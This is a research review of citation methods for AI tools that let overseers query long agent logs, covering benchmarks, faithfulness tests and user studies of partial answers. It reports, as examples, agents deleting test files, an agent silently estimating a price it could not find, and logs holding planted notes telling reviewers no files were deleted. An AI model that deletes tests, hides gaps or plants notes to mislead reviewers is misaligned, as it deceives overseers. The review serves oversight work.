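Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of model calls doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can use fewer calls by more than a constant factor.

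The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Liaw and colleagues treat the model's output as a smooth function of how strongly each token is suppressed, and expand it into terms for single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. Stability requires the terms to shrink quickly as the groups get larger. The researchers found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and tested the algorithm there on a small retrieval task. The algorithm needs access to the model's internals, and each of its calls to the model takes more computation than an ordinary one. It removes what looked like a basic obstacle, but it isn't yet practical for long logs.

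### Adding citations afterwards

A separate model can also add the citations after the answer is finished. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version, a set of additional weights for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. Software numbers the sentences in the answer and the source documents. For each sentence of the answer, the model returns a list of source sentence numbers. The software then validates this output and converts the numbers into exact spans.

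To test it, they had the much larger Llama-3.1-70B answer the English questions in LongBench-Cite with citations. They then removed those citations and had the IBM model supply new ones for the same answers.

| Source | Citation F1, Llama's own citations | Citation F1, IBM model's citations |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | 26.1 | 62.0 |
| MultiFieldQA | 49.7 | 74.3 |
| HotpotQA | 30.2 | 65.4 |
| GovReport | 62.0 | 75.4 |

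The IBM scores leave out 4 of the 585 questions because the model ran out of memory on them. On ALCE, a benchmark that requires only the right passage, IBM's model scored 59.8 and Llama scored 59.7. The smaller model's main advantage was therefore in locating exact sentences.

It is less clear whether citing afterwards is better in general. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* that citing afterwards achieved high coverage with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favoured precision. ("Coverage" here describes the citations, not the share of a log that a model read.) IBM found the opposite pattern on ALCE, where citations added afterwards had higher precision and lower recall. The choice of models may matter more than when the citations are added.

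Separating the citing model from the answering model is useful for log queries because the citing model could take a finished claim, such as one of Docent's categories, and search the original transcripts for support. The overseer then wouldn't have to trace the claim back through the summaries. If the citing model found no support, the claim would deserve a closer look. But the tool should record what each model read, because the citing model might find support in a transcript that the answering model never received. The citation would then be correct but misleading about how the tool reached its answer.

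### Verbatim quotes

A tool can avoid sentence numbers by having the model copy out its evidence and then using ordinary software to search the source for the quoted words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about medical guidelines. They counted a quote as verbatim if it matched the source exactly, differed only in formatting such as capitals, or used an ellipsis to skip words in the middle.

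| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims that the quotes fully support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

All of Opus 5's quotes passed the check, compared with 69.0% of Haiku 4.5's. Opus 5's low rate of full support came almost entirely from quotes that supported only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the guideline sections Opus 5 had read for better quotes, they could fully support 85.1% of its claims, so the model had usually read the evidence it needed but quoted too little of it.

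The looser matching rules would be risky for logs. The command `git rm --dry-run tests/test_login.py` only lists what it would delete. If a model replaced `--dry-run` with an ellipsis, the quote could pass the check and appear to prove that the file was deleted. Log lines can also repeat, so a search for "41 passed" might find forty matches, and the model also has to name the transcript and message.

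### An interface that returns positions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers citations as a built-in feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, in a copy from November 2026, the developer sends documents with the question and turns the feature on. The interface splits plain text into sentences. Each cited statement in the reply comes with the document's number, the cited text, and that text's start and end character positions. For PDFs, the interface gives page numbers instead of character positions.

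The model outputs a short reference in a standard format, and software uses it to extract the quoted text from the document, so the model doesn't type out the quote itself. A May 2026 copy of Anthropic's documentation states that citations are ["guaranteed to contain valid pointers"](Anthropic) to the documents supplied.

That guarantee means only that the pointer leads to an existing passage. The passage may not support the statement, and other statements may have no citation.

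Several details matter for logs:

- Sentence splitting suits prose better than logs, where lines often lack full stops. Anthropic recommends custom blocks for transcripts, and the interface then cites blocks by number. A developer could make each log line a block.
- The model receives a document's title and its "context" field but can't cite them. If a developer put the time or the agent's name there, no citation could point to it.
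- The feature can't cite images, so it can't point to a screenshot in a log.
- A prompt that demands only structured data may produce few or no citations. Anthropic suggests requesting one line per field and having software check that each field has a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither.

The positions also refer to the text the developer sent. If the tool removed fields or trimmed outputs first, character 5,000 of that text won't be character 5,000 of the log, so the tool has to store the original position of every block.

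In early 2025, Chuang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 81.3 for this feature on LongBench-Cite, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SelfCite's best result was 79.1, with a much smaller model. The interface didn't split Chinese text properly at the time, so its citations of Chinese text averaged about 800 tokens until the researchers split the text themselves. A log in an unusual format could cause a similar failure, and an overseer would notice that the citations were very long.

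### Comparing the methods on a million-token log

The table estimates what each method would cost for a log of just under a million tokens and an answer with ten statements. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens in October 2026, with no surcharge for long inputs. The table applies that price to every method so they can be compared, and excludes output costs and any savings from caching.

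| Method | Text the models read | Cost | Does every pointer lead to real text? | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence numbers while writing (LongCite) | The log once | $4 | Only if software checks the numbers | Support |
| Verbatim quotes | The log once | $4 | Only for quotes that pass the check | Support |
| Anthropic's interface | The log once | $4 | Yes, according to its documentation | Support |
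| Separate model afterwards | The log twice | $8 | Yes, if software validates the output | Support |
| SelfCite, selecting among candidates | The log about 49 times | $196 | Only if software checks the numbers | Support, tested by effect |
| SelfCite, after training | The log once | $4 | Only if software checks the numbers | Support, trained on effect |
| ContextCite, 32 calls | The log once, then half of it 32 times | $68 | Yes, because it scores existing sentences | Cause |
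| ContextCite, 256 calls | The log once, then half of it 256 times | $516 | Yes, because it scores existing sentences | Cause |

The SelfCite figure assumes 4.8 different candidates for each of the ten statements and one nearly full reading to test each candidate. ContextCite can score all ten statements from the same set of calls. Removing one line at a time would be far more expensive. A 50,000-line log would require 50,000 readings and cost about $200,000.

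A separate citing model doesn't have to read the whole log again. If a search first narrowed the log to 40 chunks of 128 tokens, as in some of the experiments with GLM-4, the second reading would cost about two cents. The search might miss the best evidence, but that wouldn't change the answer.

SelfCite's selection step and ContextCite also need the probability a model assigns to an existing statement. Developers who run the model themselves can calculate this, but an interface that returns only text doesn't provide it. Developers who have only such an interface could run the test on another model, but the result would describe what influenced the other model.

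For most findings, an overseer needs to see a passage that supports the statement more than to know which passage caused the model to make it. If the tool reports that an agent deleted a test, the overseer wants to see the command, and it hardly matters whether the model relied on the command or on its output. A method that returns exact positions and takes little compute is enough.

Knowing which passage caused a statement matters more when the overseer suspects that something misled the model. An agent's log can contain text that the agent wrote or copied from a website, including instructions aimed at whoever reads the log. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. The method could even find a passage to link to for a "no". If the model answered "no" because of a note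 in the log to reviewers that no files had been deleted, removing that note should make the "no" less likely. An ordinary "no" rests on the absence of evidence, so removing any one line would change very little.

An overseer could therefore request exact positions for every finding and save the causal test for the few answers that look suspicious. For a transcript of average length in the invented store (261,000 tokens), 32 extra calls would cost about $17.

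## Tests of how fine and how faithful citations are

A tool that cites exact passages needs a rule for how long they should be. In LongBench-Cite, models cite numbered sentences. Short citations like these look easier to check, but one sentence may not contain everything an overseer needs. A cited passage may also support a statement without being the one the model relied on.

### How many sentences to cite at once

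*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* tests citation size with four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers divided each document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models always received the whole document, so only the size of the blocks changed. The models' answers to 585 questions contained 60,976 statements. Another language model scored the citations, and its F1 scores matched human ones for 81% of a sample of 200 statements.

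A larger block contains more text, so it is more likely to include the evidence. To allow for this, the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. Each column of the table covers one range of that total. Each cell gives the block size with the highest F1 and its gain over the smallest block size the researchers could use in that range.

| Model | 4–7 sentences | 8–15 sentences | 16–31 sentences | 32–63 sentences |
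|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4 (+22.4%) | 4 (+66.7%) | 8 (+2.2%) | 16 (+41.8%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 (+28.8%) | 8 (+52.2%) | 16 (+34.0%) | 8 (+38.7%) |
| Llama 70B | 4 (+35.4%) | 8 (+79.5%) | 4 (+70.2%) | 32 (+38.9%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 (+47.9%) | 8 (+52.3%) | 8 (+96.7%) | 16 (+4.7%) |
| Smallest size used | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The smallest block size never came first, and in 12 of the 16 comparisons the best size was four or eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. Answer correctness hardly changed with block size, but the ranking of the models did. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS 120B ranked last of the four models with two-sentence blocks and first with 16-sentence blocks.

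The researchers attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. With small blocks, models often find the right region but not its exact edges. In the 8–15 column, models limited to single sentences cited about nine per statement, and only 30–39% of those were relevant. A single sentence may also use "he" for someone named in the sentence before. With very large blocks, models miss evidence that they found with smaller ones, apparently because of the irrelevant text.

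Part of the benefit comes from the scoring, because a block counts as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. Citation recall doesn't have this bias, since the judge considers all the cited text together, and recall also peaked below the largest size in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

However, the matching equalises the amount of cited text but not the difficulty of the statements. In the 8–15 column, Llama 70B could reach the total with one eight-sentence block, but it needed at least eight citations when each covered a single sentence. Statements that need eight separate citations are probably harder to support, so part of the 79.5% gain may come from comparing hard statements with easy ones. In a test without this matching, the researchers chose one block size for each type of question and tried it on new questions. F1 rose by 16–30%, although the larger blocks could then include more text.

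### Citing part of a sentence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took the opposite approach and cited parts of sentences. One of their examples asks when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the year calls it only "the reef" and goes on to discuss pollution. Their citation keeps the clause with the year, adds the earlier words that name the reef and leaves out the rest.

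They annotated 800 question-and-answer pairs in this way. A whole sentence was the right citation for 120 of them, part of a sentence for 280, and several separate fragments for 400. Training on such examples raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.73 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.40 to 0.65. LongCite's 8B model, which cites whole sentences, scored 0.53.

This F1 measures how many distinct words a citation shares with the human annotator's, so a model that cited a different but equally good passage would score badly. A model could also score well with a seriously wrong quotation. If the annotator marked "the agent did not delete the test" and the model left out "not", the F1 would still be 0.91.

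The two studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* measures whether cited text supports what untrained models write about long documents. Chen and colleagues measure how closely trained models reproduce human highlighting for short answers. Both found that a single sentence is often too little. One study addresses this by citing the surrounding text as well, and the other by adding only the missing words. Neither tested the trained models on long documents, so we don't know whether they would be as accurate there.

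### A turn, a tool call or a few words

A log-query tool could cite a whole turn, a single tool call with its output, or a few words.

| Unit | What the overseer would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The agent's message and every tool call it made in that turn | The deletion may be one line among thousands |
| Tool call with its output | The `git rm` command and the line that confirms it | A long output still needs dividing |
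| A few words | `rm 'tests/test_login.py'` | The words may omit an option that changes what the command did |

A tool call with its output is probably the best default unit to cite, because it keeps the command and its result together, much as a paragraph keeps a name with the sentences about it. The log-query tool could divide a long output into blocks of several lines, label each with the command, and highlight the key words in the cited block. The overseer would then have a short phrase to look at, and a small highlighting error would do little harm because the context is next to it.

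This recommendation rests on tests with articles and reports, not logs. The effort people need to check citations also needs testing. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* reports that the researchers, when annotating their sample, often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and had to search for the relevant part in blocks of 16 or more. They describe this as an impression because they didn't measure it.

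Showing a model less of each source can also make its citations less faithful. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write research briefs from either 400 or 1,500 characters of each retrieved source. The share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% with the shorter excerpts to 58% with the longer ones. But the model still cited only about 40% of the relevant papers, mainly because the search had not retrieved most of the others.

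### Whether the model relied on the passage it cites

Even a well-chosen passage may not have influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model could state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and citation would look the same as if the model had used the document.

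Because the output can't separate the two cases, they changed the input:

1. Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, answered questions with citations to five Wikipedia passages.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

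A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that relied on the original passage should not switch its citation to the altered one. But Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

These figures have no baseline in which nothing was planted. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added one and used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

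When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant passages that the model had not cited, 9.1% to 14.8% of citations moved to the planted words on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% did on web text. The comparison rate is zero because removing the words restores the original input. The comparison matters more for passages that the model already cites elsewhere. When any citation of such a passage counted, the rate was 79–90% with planted words but 100% without them, so the 79–90% came from how they had selected the passages.

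Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model did no better. Their training rewarded correct answers but not correct citations.

A switched citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the words are in the altered passage, so the model may just be following the instruction to cite the passages. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found a possible reason inside Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and found that whether the model cited the document depended heavily on names that appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals. They suggest that the model may handle citation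 separately from the answer.

In a log, `test_login.py` may appear hundreds of times, so a model that cites by matching names could easily link to a test report instead of the command that deleted the file.

### Changing a fact to see whether the answer follows

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested reliance more directly by replacing a date or number with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and repeating the question. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, while one that gives the original is probably answering from memory.

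Among the Qwen models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the answers from memory still had citations.

The rates depend on the details of the test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may be right to reject an absurd date, so the lower figure is the better estimate. Abbas and colleagues also forgot at first to change the passages' titles, which still gave the true date. This raised the model's rate from 8.2% to 18.7%.

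Software that checks whether passages support a claim did no better than chance at identifying which answers models had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That would defeat such a check on ordinary documents, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. A good checker should have noticed that the passages contradicted the answer, so the checkers they used were evidently weak too.

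ContextCite, which tests passages by removing them, also performed at chance on the one model it was tested on. It did well at finding planted instructions, but removing a passage doesn't reliably show whether the model already knew the answer.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) applied a similar test to legal rules. Models named the correct legal authority in at least two-thirds of their answers. When the researchers kept the facts the same but asked about an unrelated authority, the verdict changed in 30–77% of cases from two courts. An unchanged verdict is not always unfaithful, because two rules can lead to the same outcome. An overseer checking whether an agent broke a rule could try this test by substituting a rule that the agent plainly followed.

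Memory is probably a smaller problem for private logs, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. A model might still assume that an agent did what agents usually do, or remember files from a public project. To test for this, a developer could copy the log, rename `test_login.py` to `test_billing.py` everywhere, and check that the answer uses the new name. Leaving the old name in summaries or metadata would repeat the mistake with the titles.

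### A correct citation beside an unread passage

An answer can be wrong even when its citation is precise, correct and faithful. For example, an agent in the invented store might run a clean-up script that prints 60,000 tokens, of which the tool supplies only the first 20,000.

| Position in the output | Text | Did the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token 9,000 | `Deleted tests/test_login.py` | Yes |
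| Token 59,990 | `Dry run complete. No files changed.` | No |

The model answers that the agent deleted `test_login.py` and cites the line at token 9,000. The answer is wrong, because the script was only listing what it would delete and the file is still there. But the cited line supports the statement, so citation recall and precision are both 1. The answer would also pass the renaming test, because the model relied on that line.

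A "yes" based on a partial reading is normally still correct, but only if the cited passage is enough to establish it. Here, understanding the line would have required reading the script's last line. The opposite error is also possible. If "Restored tests/test_login.py" appeared before the cap and "Restore failed, changes undone" after it, the model would wrongly reassure the overseer.

The coverage manifest would list the output as truncated, but an overseer who follows the link may never check the manifest. The software could combine the two records and mark the citation "from an output of which the model read 20,000 of 60,000 tokens". It could also have the model read the rest of any truncated output it cites before answering. At $4 per million tokens, the price used to compare citation methods, reading the other 40,000 tokens would cost 16 cents.

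### Whether benchmarks score "not found"

Most citation tests focus on answers that have something to cite. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* leaves uncited statements out of its main comparison, and Khan and Bhuyan dropped every "I don't know" reply, which made up 15–52% of the total depending on the model and dataset. *MCiteBench* (2025), a benchmark for documents with images, scores citation quality, source reliability and answer accuracy, but has no separate score for refusing to answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) excludes questions whose documents can't support an answer. It also reports that yes-or-no questions, the type an overseer is likely to ask, had the lowest citation rates in every dataset.

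A few tests do score unanswerable questions. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses Trust-Score, which averages answer correctness, citation quality and how well a model recognises when the documents contain no answer. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, include questions with false premises, such as one about the placebo group in a study that had none. Eight models scored between 0.478 and 0.870 on these questions.

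Those scores are less informative than they look. All of them are multiples of 1/23, so the sample probably had only 23 such questions, with the two best models ahead of the next two by two questions. A reply gets full marks if the model refuses or if every passage it quotes is in the paper. A model could therefore accept the false premise, quote an irrelevant sentence from the paper and still get full marks.

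Unanswerable questions are difficult to write because the writer has to establish that no answer exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) includes 100 questions per subject area that have no correct citation. The researchers left out US state courts because their database of decisions was incomplete, so an invented case might have turned out to be real. Like an overseer, they needed complete coverage before they could be sure of a "no".

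A high citation score is therefore little evidence that a tool's negative answers are reliable. Tests that score refusals check whether a model reports that the supplied documents lack an answer, which is only part of what an overseer needs to know. A benchmark for log-query tools would also need to withhold text from the tool.

| Deletion in the log? | Text supplied | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
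| Yes, in the supplied text | All or part | "Yes", with a citation |
| No | All | "No", with a record of full coverage |
| Yes, but only in the withheld text | Part | "Not found in the text read", with a list of what was unread |
| No | Part | "Not found in the text read", with a list of what was unread |

The correct answer is the same in the last two rows because the model may receive identical text in both. A benchmark that accepted a plain "no" in the last row would give credit for a lucky guess.

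## Experiments on how people treat incomplete answers

"Not found in the text read" can be the right answer, but it helps only if the overseer treats it differently from a plain "no". No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing overseers of AI logs how much of the log the model read. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who checked the work of web-browsing agents, read charts with missing values, or used a chatbot that displayed what it had retrieved.

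### Four ways an overseer might respond

Suppose an AI log-query tool regularly tells an overseer that no test files were deleted. The tool reads the whole store for half the queries and 72% of the tokens for the other half, as in the invented example. If recall is 0.9 and the chance of a deletion was 10% before the query, the chance after a "no" is 1.1% with full coverage and 3.8% with partial coverage. An overseer who can't tell the two cases apart should estimate 2.5% for both. A manifest could change that estimate in several ways.

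| Prediction | Overseer's estimate if the tool read everything | Overseer's estimate if it read 72% |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest improves judgement | Falls towards 1.1% | Rises towards 3.8% |
| The overseer ignores it | Stays at 2.5% | Stays at 2.5% |
| It lowers trust even in sound answers | Rises | Rises, perhaps well past 3.8% |
| It gives false assurance | Falls | Falls |

An experiment has to include both complete and incomplete answers to distinguish good judgement from general distrust. If people saw only incomplete answers, either could explain a drop in confidence. The ideal change in confidence is also small here, and a seven-point scale might not detect it. The change would be larger for an overseer who starts with a 50% suspicion, since the two risks are then 9% and 26%.

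Effects on confidence, accuracy and what people do next need to be measured separately. For example, an overseer might read the manifest, retry the six failed calls and feel exactly as confident as before. Most of the experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes.

### Checking an agent's work with its gaps marked

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent.

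In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to find all the appetisers with tuna on a recipe site. Only one of ten attempts produced the correct list, and in most of the others the agent had not scrolled through the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". It probably is for planning a dinner, but not for overseeing a log, where the missing sixth could contain a deletion. Another task was to find ticket prices for an aquarium. In six of twelve attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

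The third study was a controlled comparison with twelve new participants. Each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four of the answers, participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. "Unknown" meant that the agent had not found enough information, which is loosely similar to "skipped" in a coverage manifest.

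The times and confidence ratings in this table are the researchers' averages, and the counts follow from those averages.

| Result | Steps and screenshots | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
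| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist helped people catch errors faster but not more often. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting good answers. More worryingly, people using the checklist were as confident when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a correct one. Without it, they were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted, so their doubt was a useful warning.

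The increase in confidence in wrong answers is estimated from only 11 judgements in each condition. Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero. The calculation also treats the judgements as independent, although some participants must have contributed more than one.

The design of the checklist may explain part of the effect. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. The researchers suspect these ticks raised confidence. Software that fills in a manifest from its own records would avoid such false ticks. But even accurate entries could reassure people too much, because they don't show how well the model read the text.

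Participants in the third study also had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the result was correct. The second study offered the option "insufficient information to confirm", which is closer to what an overseer should conclude from many partial readings. Some participants who gave a doubtful "yes" in the third study might have chosen that option instead.

One participant said they could check only individual facts and trusted that the agent's search was complete. A manifest would address this problem. Three others wondered whether the agent had missed better sources, and every participant found the agent insufficiently thorough on at least one task. So people do think about coverage, at least when asked to check an answer.

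Checking can also make people confident without giving them the right evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how well they caught defects varied widely. Someone overseeing a log query could similarly open every cited passage, find each one accurate, and never ask about the 17 million tokens the tool didn't read.

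### What marking the gaps does to confidence and accuracy

Researchers in data visualisation have studied a simpler problem, how people read charts with missing values. In 2005, Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd gave 30 people line graphs in one of three designs. According to *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of the field, the first design drew missing values as zeros, the second left a break in the line, and the third added an icon to the break that gave the reason. People could fail to notice missing data when the graph showed zeros. Some drew general conclusions from partial data even when they had noticed the gap. Participants preferred the design that gave a reason.

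Drawing a missing value as zero is the same mistake as counting a failed model call as a "no". The experiment by Eaton and colleagues is weak evidence for marking gaps, however. *Where's My Data?* (Song and Szafir, 2018) reports that it found no significant differences between the designs, and that people interpreted the graphs confidently even when critical data was missing. With about ten people per design, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly 1.3 standard deviations.

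Song and Szafir ran a much larger study, with 303 crowdworkers in four experiments. Each chart showed the number of tweets in each minute of an hour, with up to 30% of the 60 values missing at random. Participants judged which half-hour had the higher average or the larger rate of change. They also rated their confidence and the data's credibility, completeness and reliability from 1 to 7. The researchers combined completeness and reliability into a score for perceived quality.

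They compared seven designs for each type of chart. One left out the missing values, and the others replaced them with estimates marked by colour, fading, outlines or error bars. The table compares the charts that left values out to those that showed estimates with error bars attached to the line or bar.

| Task | Perceived quality, values left out | Perceived quality, estimates with error bars | Accuracy, values left out | Accuracy, estimates with error bars |
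|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, average | 3.60 | 4.53 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Line graph, trend | 4.19 | 4.85 | 62.6% | 64.9% |
| Bar chart, average | 3.60 | 4.82 | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Bar chart, trend | 4.18 | 4.81 | 60.3% | 61.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The design significantly affected accuracy only for averages in bar charts, but it affected perceived quality in all four experiments. Every design had the same share of missing data, so most of the difference in perceived quality came from the presentation. Confidence varied less between designs. For averages in line graphs, it was 4.29 with missing values left out and 4.63 with estimates and error bars.

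Participants rated the data's quality lower as more of it was missing, which is the response a well-designed manifest should produce. But Song and Szafir warn that error bars attached to the line may keep perceived quality high as actual quality falls, and could bias decisions. They say this possibility needs further testing.

Accuracy also depended on how the researchers filled gaps. For averages in line graphs, it was 70.6% when they replaced missing values with zeros and 81.2% when they drew a straight line between the neighbouring values. This supports keeping failed calls separate from negative answers, although zeros gave the highest accuracy for trends in bar charts.

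If 18 of 60 values in a chart are missing at random, the remaining 42 usually still show which half-hour had more tweets, so people who ignored the gaps lost little. A log-query tool can't estimate an unread transcript from its neighbours, and one unread line can turn a "no" into a "yes". A line graph with a break also looks incomplete even without a label, whereas a "no" looks the same however much of the log the tool read. Overseers therefore have more to gain from a manifest than chart readers had from marked gaps, but the chart experiments can't show how much they would gain in practice.

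Explaining why data is missing can make people more confident in their decisions. In a 2014 experiment by Andreasson and Riveiro, which the same survey describes, people made decisions from displays that left missing values blank, blurred them, or left them blank with an explanation. They preferred the display with the explanation and were most confident when using it. A manifest that lists "4 time-outs, 2 refusals" may similarly reassure readers about the gaps, even though the reasons don't reveal what was in the unread text.

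The best display may also depend on the question. In a 2022 experiment with 732 people, Bäuerle and colleagues tested ways of showing missing values in parallel coordinates, charts that draw each record as a line across several axes. A separate axis for missing values worked best for estimating how much was missing, while leaving out the lines worked best for spotting outliers. So a display that makes the unread share obvious might not be the best one for deciding whether to trust a particular "no".

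### What people do with a partial answer

Some analysts prefer to act on partial results instead of waiting. In *Trust Me, I'm Partially Right*, Fisher, Popov and colleagues (2012) worked with three teams of analysts on a system that showed query results from growing samples of very large databases, where full queries could take all night. The researchers concluded that partial results could speed up the analysts' work and encourage them to explore more questions. This suggests that people can trust an openly incomplete answer enough to use it, but it doesn't establish how often acting on one would be a mistake.

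An analyst can watch an average settle as the sample grows, but an overseer looking for a single deletion would keep seeing "none found so far" at 10%, 20% and 30% coverage, until the tool reached it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the log contains one deletion, at a random place, and the tool never misses a deletion in what it reads. Finding nothing in half the log lowers that chance only to 5.3%, though the repeated message might feel like stronger evidence.

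The way missing data is reported can change how people work. In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2021), 18 people chose a portfolio from 81 anonymised stocks, some with missing figures. Nine used a chart that hid any stock missing a figure the chart displayed and gave only the number hidden. The other nine saw those stocks at estimated positions with error bars. This is close to comparing a bare coverage percentage with a list of the missing units.

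Six of the nine people who saw only the count struggled to work out which stocks or figures were missing. People in that group often abandoned their original strategy because they couldn't make the comparisons they had planned. Those who saw the individual gaps kept to their plans more consistently and expressed more confidence in their choices. One said they had deliberately included a stock with a missing value. The two groups didn't differ significantly in mental effort or frustration.

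The study didn't measure whether either group chose better stocks, so it can't show whether the higher confidence was justified. The group that saw the gaps also had the estimates, which a manifest can't provide for unread transcripts. But a bare count should also be hard to act on in a manifest. An overseer who learns only that 28% of the tokens went unread can't retry the failed calls or pull out the unfinished runs, because the figure doesn't identify them.

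*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot that comes closer to showing coverage. It answers questions about a company's emails, files, meetings and messages. A map beside the chat shows the roughly 10,000 items as small circles grouped by topic. When the chatbot retrieves items for an answer, the map highlights them and leaves the others visible, so users can see which items the model did not receive.

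Fourteen people did similar tasks with an ordinary chatbot and then with VizCopilot. With the ordinary chatbot, they devised ways to find out what it had used, such as repeating or rewording a question to see whether the answer changed. These methods took considerable time and generally didn't work. With VizCopilot's map, they could spot a missing topic at a glance. For example, a user who asked for a summary of everything related to marketing could see that an important marketing topic wasn't highlighted. Most participants then added or removed groups of items and tried again, and a manifest should encourage this kind of next step.

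The model also confused employees who had the same name, and 10 of the 14 participants identified this error by looking at the files in the map. This is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues give no matching figure for the ordinary chatbot, and everyone used VizCopilot second, so practice may have helped. The model had received the text it got wrong, so the error concerns misreading more than coverage. Participants reported more trust and confidence with the map, but the study didn't measure whether they trusted better answers more.

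### Whether citations reassure people

Links to evidence could make people more careful or simply more comfortable. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished run: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citation-like links from names and actions to annotated screenshots, and an early version of the checklist. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct one.

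| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

People shown citations caught about half the wrong answers and spent the least time on them. Their tasks differed from those for the other displays and may have been quicker to check, so the differences between displays could come from the tasks. The researchers call this study exploratory.

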